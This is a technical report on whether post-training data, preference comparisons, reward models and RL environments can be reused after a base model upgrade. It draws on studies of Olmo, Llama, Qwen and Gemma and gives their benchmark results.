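When old weight changes don't fit the new base model, a developer can still train it with the same examples and recipe. This requires another training run but avoids a new search for a good training method, which can take far more resources than a single run.

### What reuse saves

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, looked for the best data to train agents that write code and work at a command line. They compared 95 sources of tasks by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 examples from each. Each run took 160 GPU hours, so the comparison used about 15,000 GPU hours. They used further comparisons to decide how to mix the sources, which tasks to leave out and which model should demonstrate the solutions.

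Raoof and colleagues then used these choices to train Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, and its average on seven agent tests rose from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent. When they checked the number of sources again at that size, the four sources they had picked on the small model remained close to the best, with eight doing slightly better and sixteen worse. They also found that language models were good at picking out useful tasks for agents, as earlier work had found for reasoning data.

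Applying finished data to another model can take little compute. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained several code models on one dataset of about 100,000 examples. A training run took about an hour on eight GPUs, and running eight tests on the resulting model took about another hour. The whole project used about 1,100 GPU hours, excluding the commercial models that helped build the dataset. For small models, evaluation can therefore take as long as training, and developers can't skip it after changing the base model.

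### From Tülu 3 to Olmo Hybrid

The Allen Institute for AI has carried one recipe across several base models. The recipe began with *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters. The developers took some prompts from public datasets and generated others to teach particular skills. They used one set of tests while designing the recipe, then a second, unseen set to check that their choices did not merely suit the first.

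*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes applying the same three stages to the institute's own base models. The developers kept Tülu 3's categories of tests but searched again for SFT and DPO settings. They post-trained the 32B model after releasing the 7B and 13B versions, and chose its settings separately. They also switched its reinforcement learning algorithm to GRPO, which did not need a reward model. Reinforcement learning improved scores at both smaller sizes. The 13B model also beat Tülu 3 8B, but it is larger and has a different base, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the recipe carried over.

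Olmo 3 kept the three post-training stages but changed much of the data, notably by adding reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ettinger and colleagues also kept OLMo 2's division of base model training into stages, each with its own data and learning rate. Their main training code ran everything up to SFT but did not yet support DPO or reinforcement learning. Anyone who introduces a new kind of layer may therefore have to implement it in more than one codebase before running the full recipe.

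For the next model, described in *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of Olmo 3 7B's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of accessing earlier tokens individually. They otherwise kept the design and training as close to Olmo 3 as they could. For midtraining, they used the data prepared for Olmo 3 32B, a lightly filtered version of the 7B model's mix, and doubled the batch size.

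| Test area | Olmo 3 7B before midtraining | After | Gain | Olmo Hybrid before midtraining | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 59.8 | +36.5 | 27.0 | 61.2 | +34.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 32.1 | +12.5 | 17.1 | 32.9 | +15.8 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.3 | +3.3 | 67.4 | 70.9 | +3.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder general knowledge) | 31.2 | 36.6 | +5.4 | 35.7 | 43.1 | +7.4 |

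Training a new architecture on nearly the same data produced nearly the same gains. Merrill and colleagues merged two midtraining runs for Olmo Hybrid, as the institute had done for Olmo 3 32B, so the model's match with Olmo 3 7B is close but not exact.

Olmo 3's method for handling long texts carried over less completely, since it worked in Olmo Hybrid but an alternative worked better. The method, YaRN, adjusts the signals that mark each token's position. With YaRN, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3. Because recurrent layers already keep track of order, Merrill and colleagues also tried removing the position signals after midtraining, which raised the score to 85.0.

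The developers also applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to Olmo Hybrid, which they call a proof of concept. Over the whole lineage, the order of the stages has changed least, while they have replaced or adjusted the data, algorithms and settings.

### The same instruction data on different models

Controlled comparisons hold the data fixed and change only the model. Many start from models that already have some post-training, so the models also differ in that earlier training.

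Erfanian and colleagues studied autocomplete, in which a model sees the code before and after a gap and fills it in. Small models often invent methods or variables that the project does not contain. The training examples were real completions from public code, so they didn't depend on any one model's way of writing. The team trained three models on them with identical settings, changing only the markers that each model uses for a gap. This table gives the percentage of exact matches on Delulu, a test of such inventions:

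| Starting model | Before | After | Gain | Before, cut to length | After, cut to length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 42.9 | 61.7 | +18.8 | 48.8 | 61.8 | +13.0 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 43.9 | 59.3 | +15.4 | 48.2 | 59.6 | +11.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.6 | 58.7 | +35.1 | 46.2 | 58.8 | +12.6 |

In the last three columns, Erfanian and colleagues cut each answer to the number of lines in the correct one. An untrained model often writes the right line and then keeps going, which counts as a failure in the first three columns. CodeLlama did this constantly, and most of its 35-point gain came from learning when to stop. When answers were cut to length, the same data improved all three models by 11 to 13 points.

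The correction also shows that training hurt performance on a test of completing blocks of code. The trained Qwen model scored 26.3, against 30.1 for its length-corrected starting point. The corresponding scores were 29.8 against 32.7 for StarCoder2 and 19.4 against 28.8 for CodeLlama. Erfanian and colleagues' own scores therefore contradict their claim that the trained models still win on every test after the correction.

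The amount of data a model needs can differ even within one family. Training on 20,000 of the examples raised the 3B Qwen model's score on Delulu from 45.9 to 53.2 but cut the 7B model's score from 42.9 to 26.9. With 50,000 examples, the 7B model reached 61.7. Testing the 20,000-example set on the 3B model alone would not have revealed the drop in the 7B model's score.

Chat data can be even less predictable. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained two small chat models on 4,000 responses that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had written for adults and children. A judge model then compared each model with the version before training. Excluding ties, the trained Qwen2.5-3B won 79.0 per cent of its comparisons, while Google's Gemma 3 4B won 50.1 per cent, which means no improvement.

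Gemma may already have been as good as the examples, in which case it already had the gain they offered. But Wiliński and colleagues also used the same examples to train a reward on the differences between GPT-5.1's responses and the model's own, then used that reward for reinforcement learning after SFT. Gemma's win rate rose to 61.8 per cent and Qwen's to 85.8 per cent. This suggests that plain imitation had missed part of an available gain on Gemma. However, the reward also draws on a third model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so some of the improvement may come from those ratings.

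The closest test of an ordinary upgrade comes from models that read images as well as text. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning data to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are average scores on four tests of mathematics with images (DAPO is a variant of GRPO):

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Gain | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gain |
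|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | – | 48.9 | – |
| SFT | 47.7 | +8.6 | 53.6 | +4.7 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | +6.6 | 54.2 | +5.3 |
| DAPO | 47.0 | +7.9 | 56.0 | +7.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 50.2 | +11.1 | 55.2 | +6.3 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 50.6 | +11.5 | 55.9 | +7.0 |

The newer model scored higher before any of this training than the older one did after SFT. The old data still helped, but the gain from SFT fell by almost half, so the newer model already had part of the improvement that SFT had given the older one.

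Gains do not always shrink with a new generation, though. The same SFT data added 2.7 points to Qwen2-VL-2B and 8.1 to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The newer model is also 50% larger, so either its size or its better pretraining may have helped it learn from the examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four models, generated some of the reasoning traces in the data, so those traces are on-policy or nearly so for that model.

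### The same reinforcement learning on different models

Reinforcement learning gives a recipe less control over the result, because the model produces the behaviour that training strengthens. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with the same algorithm and 200 training steps. They then tested both models on mathematics and on 14 tasks outside it. This table gives a selection of the results:

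| Test | Qwen3 before | Change | Gemma 3 before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | +11.9 | 80.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | +18.8 | 25.9 | +2.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | +11.8 | 69.3 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | −8.2 | 43.3 | +9.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | +13.5 | 76.5 | −8.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | +41.8 | 52.3 | +26.3 |
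| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | −6.6 | 69.3 | −1.2 |

On eight of the 14 other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse. Two of the eight involve a change of less than a point, but the differences on the other six are large enough to matter to a developer. A recipe that improved tool use on the old model could make it worse on the new one, and a developer could not tell this from the mathematics scores.

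The comparison is seriously confounded because Qwen3-14B-Base had no post-training, while Google had already instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemma's smaller gain in mathematics may reflect that earlier training, and Qwen's very large gain on CoQA probably comes partly from learning to give answers in the expected form. The experiment shows that the result depends on the starting model, but it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of earlier post-training.

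Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training mixture raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 33.1 to 46.2. Cheng and colleagues did not try this mixture on Gemma.

They explain the opposite movements with a simplified model of reasoning, in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training strengthens the strategies that succeed on the training problems and suppresses the others. The surviving strategies keep the proportions they had in the starting model. On a new task, if the skill of carrying out each strategy has not changed, then:

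chance of choosing a strategy that works = starting share of strategies that training favours and that work here ÷ starting share of all strategies that training favours

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics training favours algebra and checking cases. On some other task, only checking cases and simulation work.

| Strategy | First model before | After | Second model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
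| Algebra | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Checking cases | 30% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Simulation | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Guessing | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance of a strategy that works | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The same training helps the first model, which had often guessed, and harms the second, which had relied on simulation. The derivation assumes that all tasks share a fixed list of strategies and that internal features don't change during training. Neither assumption holds exactly in real models, but the account fits the pattern of results and explains why a developer can't predict side effects from the training data alone.

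SFT on mathematics had worse side effects. Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B, which raised AIME 2024 scores by 48.7 points for Qwen and 5.5 for Gemma. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 29.4 to 18.8 for Qwen and from 30.5 to 8.9 for Gemma. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to the fact that the solutions came from a close relative of the Qwen model.

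### Why the stages depend on one another

A developer might hope to upgrade one stage at a time, keeping the best-scoring SFT data and the best reinforcement learning setup. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often organise the work this way, with separate teams that each pursue their own scores. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters to test whether a better score after SFT leads to a better one after reinforcement learning.

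A higher score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often doesn't lead to a better result after reinforcement learning. For one set of models based on Llama 3 8B, the SFT score explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the final result. Repeating the same examples was one cause. On Mistral-NeMo-12B, eight passes over the data used four times the compute of two passes and gave a higher SFT score, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Selecting the shortest examples had a similar effect. These examples resemble what the model would have written anyway, so it learns them quickly, but they prepare it less well for reinforcement learning.

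The relationship also changes with the model. As Kang and colleagues increased the number of SFT examples, Mistral-NeMo's scores rose both after SFT and after the subsequent reinforcement learning. With the same procedure, Qwen3-4B's SFT score rose substantially, but its score after reinforcement learning stayed the same. When they instead made more passes over the examples, Qwen3-4B's final score fell.

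They found two better predictors of the final result. One is the model's loss (prediction error) on reasoning examples held out of training, which rises sharply when the model has memorised its training data. The other is the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. A developer can measure both after SFT and before reinforcement learning, so they are a useful check on whether old SFT data suits a new base.

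Too little SFT can also be a problem. When Raoof and colleagues applied agent reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B, its average on three tests rose only from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent. When they started from a version with some SFT on agent tasks, the average rose from 15.1 to 21.7 per cent. They conclude that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from reinforcement learning, but they didn't compare this result with reinforcement learning from a more heavily trained SFT model. Their comparison therefore shows that the model needs some competence first, but doesn't establish how much SFT is too much.

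Upgrading the base model can make a whole training stage unnecessary. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, running SFT before DAPO raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 3.6 points compared with DAPO alone, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 0.1. A developer using the newer model could have skipped SFT, at least for these tests, but would have had to try the recipe without it to find out. Yu and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs SFT to get enough answers right for reinforcement learning to work, while a stronger base model already does.

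### Bringing out abilities or adding them

Researchers disagree about whether post-training mostly makes a model use the base model's existing abilities more reliably or adds abilities that the base lacked. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence for both views. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can raise the success rate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Others reported that longer training increases that share.

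The two views predict different results when the base model changes. If post-training brings out abilities the base already has, the base limits performance. A little data should then be enough, a stronger base should reach higher scores, and a recipe that helps one base may not help another. The gains will also disappear as pretraining improves and base models start to show the abilities without post-training. If post-training adds new abilities, the data limit performance. Different bases should then reach similar scores, more data should keep helping, and old data should stay useful until a new base has learned the same things from other sources.

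In the autocomplete experiment, three models finished within three points of each other, but this is little evidence that the training added an ability. Their starting scores were 20 points apart before the correction for length and within three points of each other after it. Another result from the same experiment favours the view that training brings out abilities the model already has. The 7B Qwen model's length-corrected score on C++ rose from 32.0 to 67.2, although the training set contained no C++. The model must have learned C++ in its earlier training, and presumably took from the new examples a general habit of using names that exist in the surrounding code.

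The agent data, however, suggest that fine-tuning does more than bring out abilities the model already has. When Raoof and colleagues increased the training set for Qwen3-32B from about 32,000 to 100,000 examples, its score rose by a further 7.7 points on a set of software repair tasks and 5.0 points on a set of command-line tasks. If the training had only brought out existing abilities, the scores should have stopped improving much earlier.

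For reinforcement learning, the usual test is to give the model many attempts. Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 per problem:

| Test | Model | One attempt, before | After | 1,024 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning puzzle) | Qwen3 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
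| BoxNet | Gemma 3 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

On AIME 2024 the trained model became much more reliable but solved fewer problems overall (25, down from 27), as one would expect if training had only brought out existing abilities. But each AIME has only 30 problems, and on AIME 2025 the count rose from 23 to 25. The BoxNet results are harder to dismiss, because both models solved many more of these puzzles after training on mathematics data that contained none.

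Cheng and colleagues can explain even this without new abilities. If a model uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it will appear in a set of 1,024 attempts only about 10 per cent of the time. If training then makes the strategy a hundred times more common, the model will seem to have gained a new ability. Their study of solutions has the same problem. After training, Qwen used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), and 12.7 per cent of its solutions followed a strategy missing from 16 solutions by the untrained model. But if a model uses a strategy 5 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will miss it 44 per cent of the time.

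For a developer with a new base, a strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts is practically absent until further training makes it usable. A more important question is whether the gain from training shrinks as the base improves, and Yu and colleagues' results on two generations of 7B models provide a small test. Qwen2.5-VL started almost 10 points above Qwen2-VL. The gain from SFT fell from 8.6 to 4.7 points, perhaps because the new model had already learned part of what the examples teach. The gain from DAPO barely changed, at 7.9 and 7.1 points, so most of the higher starting score carried through to the final one. On this evidence, fixed examples lose value faster than a reinforcement learning procedure, which generates new attempts with each new model. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of problem, and GRPO's gain fell somewhat more than DAPO's, from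 6.6 to 5.3 points.

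## Reusing preference data and reward models

A developer with a new base model can reuse an old preference dataset in full, keep its prompts and collect new responses, or keep only the reward model trained on the old comparisons.

### From comparisons to a training signal

To make a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score. For each stored pair, the model scores the preferred response and the rejected one, and training reduces this loss:

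loss = −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. σ turns the difference of 0.8 into a 69 per cent chance that a person would prefer the first, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17 and training would change the weights more. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each competitor a strength, as chess ratings do.

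DPO applies the same kind of loss directly to the language model. Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy gives to it:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p/p₀) for the preferred − log(p/p₀) for the rejected])

The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy.

Both losses are computed only on the responses in the dataset. For example, an old model might often invent citations, while the new one rarely does but pads its answers with needless caveats. DPO on the old pairs trains the new model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes, and none of those pairs contain the padding. A reward model trained on the same pairs has no examples of annotators penalizing padding, so its score for a padded answer is an extrapolation. If that score is too high, reinforcement learning will produce more padding.

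### Fresh comparisons for Llama 2 and Llama 3

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta kept collecting new preference data as its chat models improved, because each improved model wrote differently and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar responses. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the chat model, and rated how much better their choice was. The team used these comparisons, which arrived weekly, to improve the reward model, used the reward model to train a better chat model, and had the latest chat models write the next responses. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive versions of the chat model this way.

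The team kept the older data it had started with, about 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly of text by other models or people. It found no sign that these comparisons hurt the reward model, and it hoped their variety would make the model harder to exploit.

On new comparisons of Llama 2 responses, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' preferences 63.2 per cent of the time. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project matched them 53.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of staleness, because Meta's model was also much larger and was trained on data from the same annotators and guidelines. Near-ties lowered both figures. Where annotators rated one response significantly better, Meta's model matched their preference 80.7 per cent of the time.

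*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds. In each, the team trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This division makes sense because a reward model learns what people prefer, and old pairs still contain information about that. DPO changes the probabilities of the stored responses, so it matters more whether the current model would write similar ones.

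In both projects, successive chat models mostly shared the same base model. Switching to a new base will often change how a model writes more than another training round did, so preference comparisons probably become outdated faster across an upgrade than these schedules suggest.

### DPO on another model's responses

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured what a developer loses by using off-policy pairs. For each prompt they sampled five responses, either from the model they were training or from a larger outside model. A reward model scored all five, and the best and worst became a pair. After DPO they ran AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. These are win rates, adjusted for length:

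| Model trained | Outside model | Before DPO | Outside model's responses | Own responses | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 47.9 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 47.9 | 57.2 | 68.4 | 45% |

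Every model except the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it did better with its own responses, though usually only slightly. Gemma-2-2B-it did about equally well with either, scoring 50.7 with Qwen's responses and 50.4 with its own.

The result reversed for a version of Mistral 7B that had only had some SFT, and Qwen's responses were clearly better than the model's own. Wang and colleagues had picked this model because they expected its light post-training to make it less sensitive to unfamiliar text, so response quality would matter most. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single model.

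After a short round of SFT, a new base model is more like that Mistral model than like a finished chat model, so old pairs may be quite useful early in its post-training and less so later. But the experiments overstate the benefit of reuse after an upgrade. Their outside responses came from models at least seven times larger than the ones in training, whereas stored responses usually come from an older and weaker model. Such responses are both unfamiliar to the new model and no better than what it can write. The Athene result shows that even responses from a strong outside model don't guarantee an improvement.

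Wang and colleagues' method combines the two sources. The outside model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response, and the model in training completes it. This raised Llama's win rate to 50.6 and Gemma's to 71.9, higher than with either source alone. Stored responses could supply the opening words in the same way if they were good enough, but the developer would still have to generate and score the rest.

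### An old reward model for a new policy

A developer can also keep the reward model and use it to score the new model's responses during reinforcement learning. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a good reward model for one language model is also good for another. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

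They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Tülu 3's DPO version, trained on the preference data that most of the reward models used, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Choosing from 16 responses | Policy after PPO |
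|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tülu 3 models, with Tülu 3 preference data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from Tülu 3 models, with other preference data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from Tülu 3 models | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(For the third column, each reward model picked one of 16 responses by the Tülu 3 SFT model. The score is an average over a different set of tests, so it isn't comparable with the last column.)

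In PPO training, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the policy, which reached 54.5. A reward model initialized from the Tülu 3 SFT model scored only 49.8 on the benchmark but raised the policy to 60.2. The choice of starting model for the reward model had a large effect on PPO results, and benchmark scores above a modest level brought no further improvement.

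Some of these runs differ only in the model from which the reward model was trained. With both preference datasets and identical settings, the policy scored 60.4 with a reward model trained from Tülu 3, and 54.5 and 55.8 with two trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct. If using the Tülu 3 reward model, which shares the policy's lineage, counts as redoing the work, the Llama-based ones recovered 6 and 27 per cent of the gain. With Tülu 3's preference data alone, the Llama-based reward model recovered about 40 per cent. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues relaxed the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

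These losses are surprisingly large, because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in post-training. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, since mixing tokenizers in PPO is complicated to implement. They therefore did not test a reward model from an entirely different base, as many upgrades would involve.

It isn't clear why the Llama-based reward models failed. They were the best at choosing among 16 finished responses from the Tülu model, so they could recognise its good answers. They failed only when PPO repeatedly updated the policy to raise its scores. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but did not show that this caused the failure. They advise reusing the recipe for a good reward model and training a new one from the current model's lineage.

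Results from Skywork AI point the other way. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied reinforcement learning to two models with several reward models. These are averages over four chat tests:

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork model, from Llama 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork model, from Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
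| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Every reward model improved Qwen2.5-7B, and the best one was based on Llama. The older Llama-based reward model lowered the Llama policy's score but raised Qwen's by almost six points. On this evidence, a reward model's quality matters more than its model family.

The two experiments differ enough that both results may hold. Liu and colleagues took their reinforcement learning prompts from their own pool of preference data, so the new reward models had probably been trained on similar prompts. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, unfamiliar prompts alone lowered the policy's score by a few points. Liu and colleagues also measured chat quality, mostly with AI judges, whereas the Tülu 3 tests include many questions with a correct answer. They didn't train a reward model from either policy's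 own SFT version, so a reward model that matched the policy more closely might have done better still. A developer who wants to keep an old reward model should therefore try it in a short reinforcement learning run, because a benchmark score alone can be badly misleading.

### Judging pairs instead of scoring single responses

The weakness may come from scoring each response separately. Munos, Valko and colleagues argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that such scores depend on which model produced the training responses, and that a model that compares two responses directly should depend on this much less.

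Suppose, for example, that people prefer response A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. This can happen when different groups want different things. Giving each response a single score can't represent these preferences. If the old model's responses mostly produce comparisons of A with B and of B with C, a reward model trained on them will rank A first and C last, and will predict that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 33 per cent. If the new model's responses mostly produce comparisons of B with C and of C with A, a reward model trained on those will rank B first and A last, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

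A pairwise preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person would choose the first. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, this estimate would match people's actual preferences regardless of who wrote the responses. Munos and colleagues therefore expect that a developer could keep a preference model from one round to the next and update it with new data, while a reward model would need complete retraining.

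Munos and colleagues concede that real preference models learn from limited data and may still depend on where that data came from. If the training data contains no needless caveats, a preference model has no better basis than a reward model for judging them. The preference model's advantage also disappears when a single consistent set of scores can explain people's choices, because a reward model with enough data then learns the same scores from any mix of pairs. Their experiments, on summarising text, illustrate their training method and don't test whether a preference model stays accurate after the policy changes.

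### Prompts, rubrics and written principles

Prompts stay useful longer than the responses to them, which is why Rufus-Air's developers reused only the prompts from an older dataset. But a prompt stops being useful once the model's answers to it are all about equally good. Meta's team made its prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. Malik and colleagues had the same problem when they compared reward models by having each one choose from sets of 16 responses. Newer chat models got so many of the 16 right that the choice hardly mattered, so the researchers generated the responses with the weaker Tülu 3 SFT model instead.

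Rubrics and written principles state what makes a response good, and they can apply to any model's answers. For the safety part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues adapted rubrics from an earlier project, CoCoNot, on when a model should decline a request. GPT-4o applied them to responses from twelve models, and people checked every example. The rubrics still worked, but Malik and colleagues left out several categories, such as subjective questions, because views on how a model should behave there keep changing. Most recent models also refused correctly already, so the researchers had to add weaker models and trick others into complying to get enough bad responses. A developer who trained a new model against these rubrics might gain little, because earlier training had already made the same improvement.

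Written guidance also improves human judgements. Liu and colleagues had annotators check preference pairs, then trained a reward model on the checked pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their checking raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. With a description of the task and guidance for each pair, the gain was 1.1 points. A full protocol, which also allowed search engines and AI assistants, raised the gain to 3.2 points. The general protocol could be reused for any later model. The guidance for each pair is harder to reuse, because a language model wrote it after being shown the two old responses.

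Human preferences may change over time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, to test whether reward models agree with human preferences. New votes can be collected at any time, and the paper gives possible changes in preferences as one reason to do so. Labelling new responses by old standards of quality would miss such changes.

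### Cleaning old comparisons

Raw public comparisons are poor training data for a new reward model, even in large amounts. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the popular public datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data had an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single-dataset model.

That test included seven preference mixtures from the Allen Institute for AI, which had made one for each size of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The reward models trained on these mixtures all scored between 68.1 and 69.4, so the language model a mixture was meant for hardly affected how well it taught a reward model general preferences.

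Cleaning made a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after people, AI judges and reward models had checked the labels. They trained reward models from several base families on the cleaned pairs. Across seven benchmarks, the reward models averaged 75.4 when built on Qwen2.5-7B, 82.8 on Gemma 2 9B and 85.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged about 74. One set of comparisons can therefore be used to train reward models on different bases, which fits the advice to keep the recipe and retrain. The benchmarks don't measure how well those reward models would handle a new policy's particular mistakes.

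### Regenerating and relabelling

A developer can get comparisons that do contain those mistakes by keeping the prompts, sampling several responses from the new model, and having an AI judge or an old reward model label them. Wang and colleagues made their on-policy pairs this way. Their reward model, ArmoRM, was based on Llama 3 8B, yet training on its labels raised Gemma-2-9B-it's win rate from 47.9 to 68.4. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model from another lineage can rank finished responses well even when it works poorly as the reward for PPO. An old reward model may therefore stay useful for longer as a labeller than as a source of reward during training.

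Machine labels are much cheaper than human labels. In an example budget, Liu and colleagues assume 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for one from an AI judge that sees human-labelled examples, and 1 cent for bulk checking, mostly by a reward model. At those prices, relabelling a set the size of Tülu 3's preference mixture for the 8B model, about 270,000 pairs, would cost $135,000 with people, $13,500 with AI judges and $2,700 with bulk checking. Relabelling Meta's 1.4 million Llama 2 comparisons by hand would cost about $700,000, and probably more because they involved conversations of several turns.

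Those prices don't include generating the new responses. Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens, so five responses to each of 270,000 prompts would total about 380 million tokens, a modest amount for a small model to generate. If a reasoning model wrote 10,000 tokens per response, the total would be 13.5 billion, and generating them could easily cost more than the labels.

Cheap labels can also do little to improve a reward model. In one round of Liu and colleagues' cleaning process, filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar examples with human labels increased their gain by 0.9 points. The difference grew over eight rounds, with the human-guided process reaching 83.0 and a version with only AI judges and a reward model reaching about 74.5. People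 fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the pairs, so most of the benefit came from a small share of the labels.

The quality of the judge matters too. On Liu and colleagues' private test, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3 per cent of the time, while their best-performing reward model did so 81.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges are probably better. A panel of all the AI judges from their project, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, averaged 86.0 across the seven benchmarks, close to their strongest reward model's 88.6.

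Better reward models may still share a bias towards text from models related to them. If so, labels from the old model's reward model will favour the new model's answers that most resemble the old model's. The measured preference is slight, but it would affect every pair, and a benchmark made of other models' responses might not reveal it. A developer can check for it by having people label a few thousand of the new model's pairs. 5,000 labels at 50 cents each would cost $2,500.

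## Reusing reinforcement learning environments

A reinforcement learning environment can be reused with a new base model without relabelling, because its grader can score whatever the new model does, whereas a stored preference pair judges only two particular responses. Developers therefore treat environments as durable. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train agents that use a browser. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes these as one-time purchases that can be reused to train future models. But a copied website can still work long after training on it has stopped improving models.

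### The parts of an environment

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) counts the state and the tools as parts of an environment, in addition to the task, the grader and the scaffold. The state is whatever the model's actions can change, such as files, running programs or a database. The tools are the actions available to the model, such as shell commands or a function that issues a refund.

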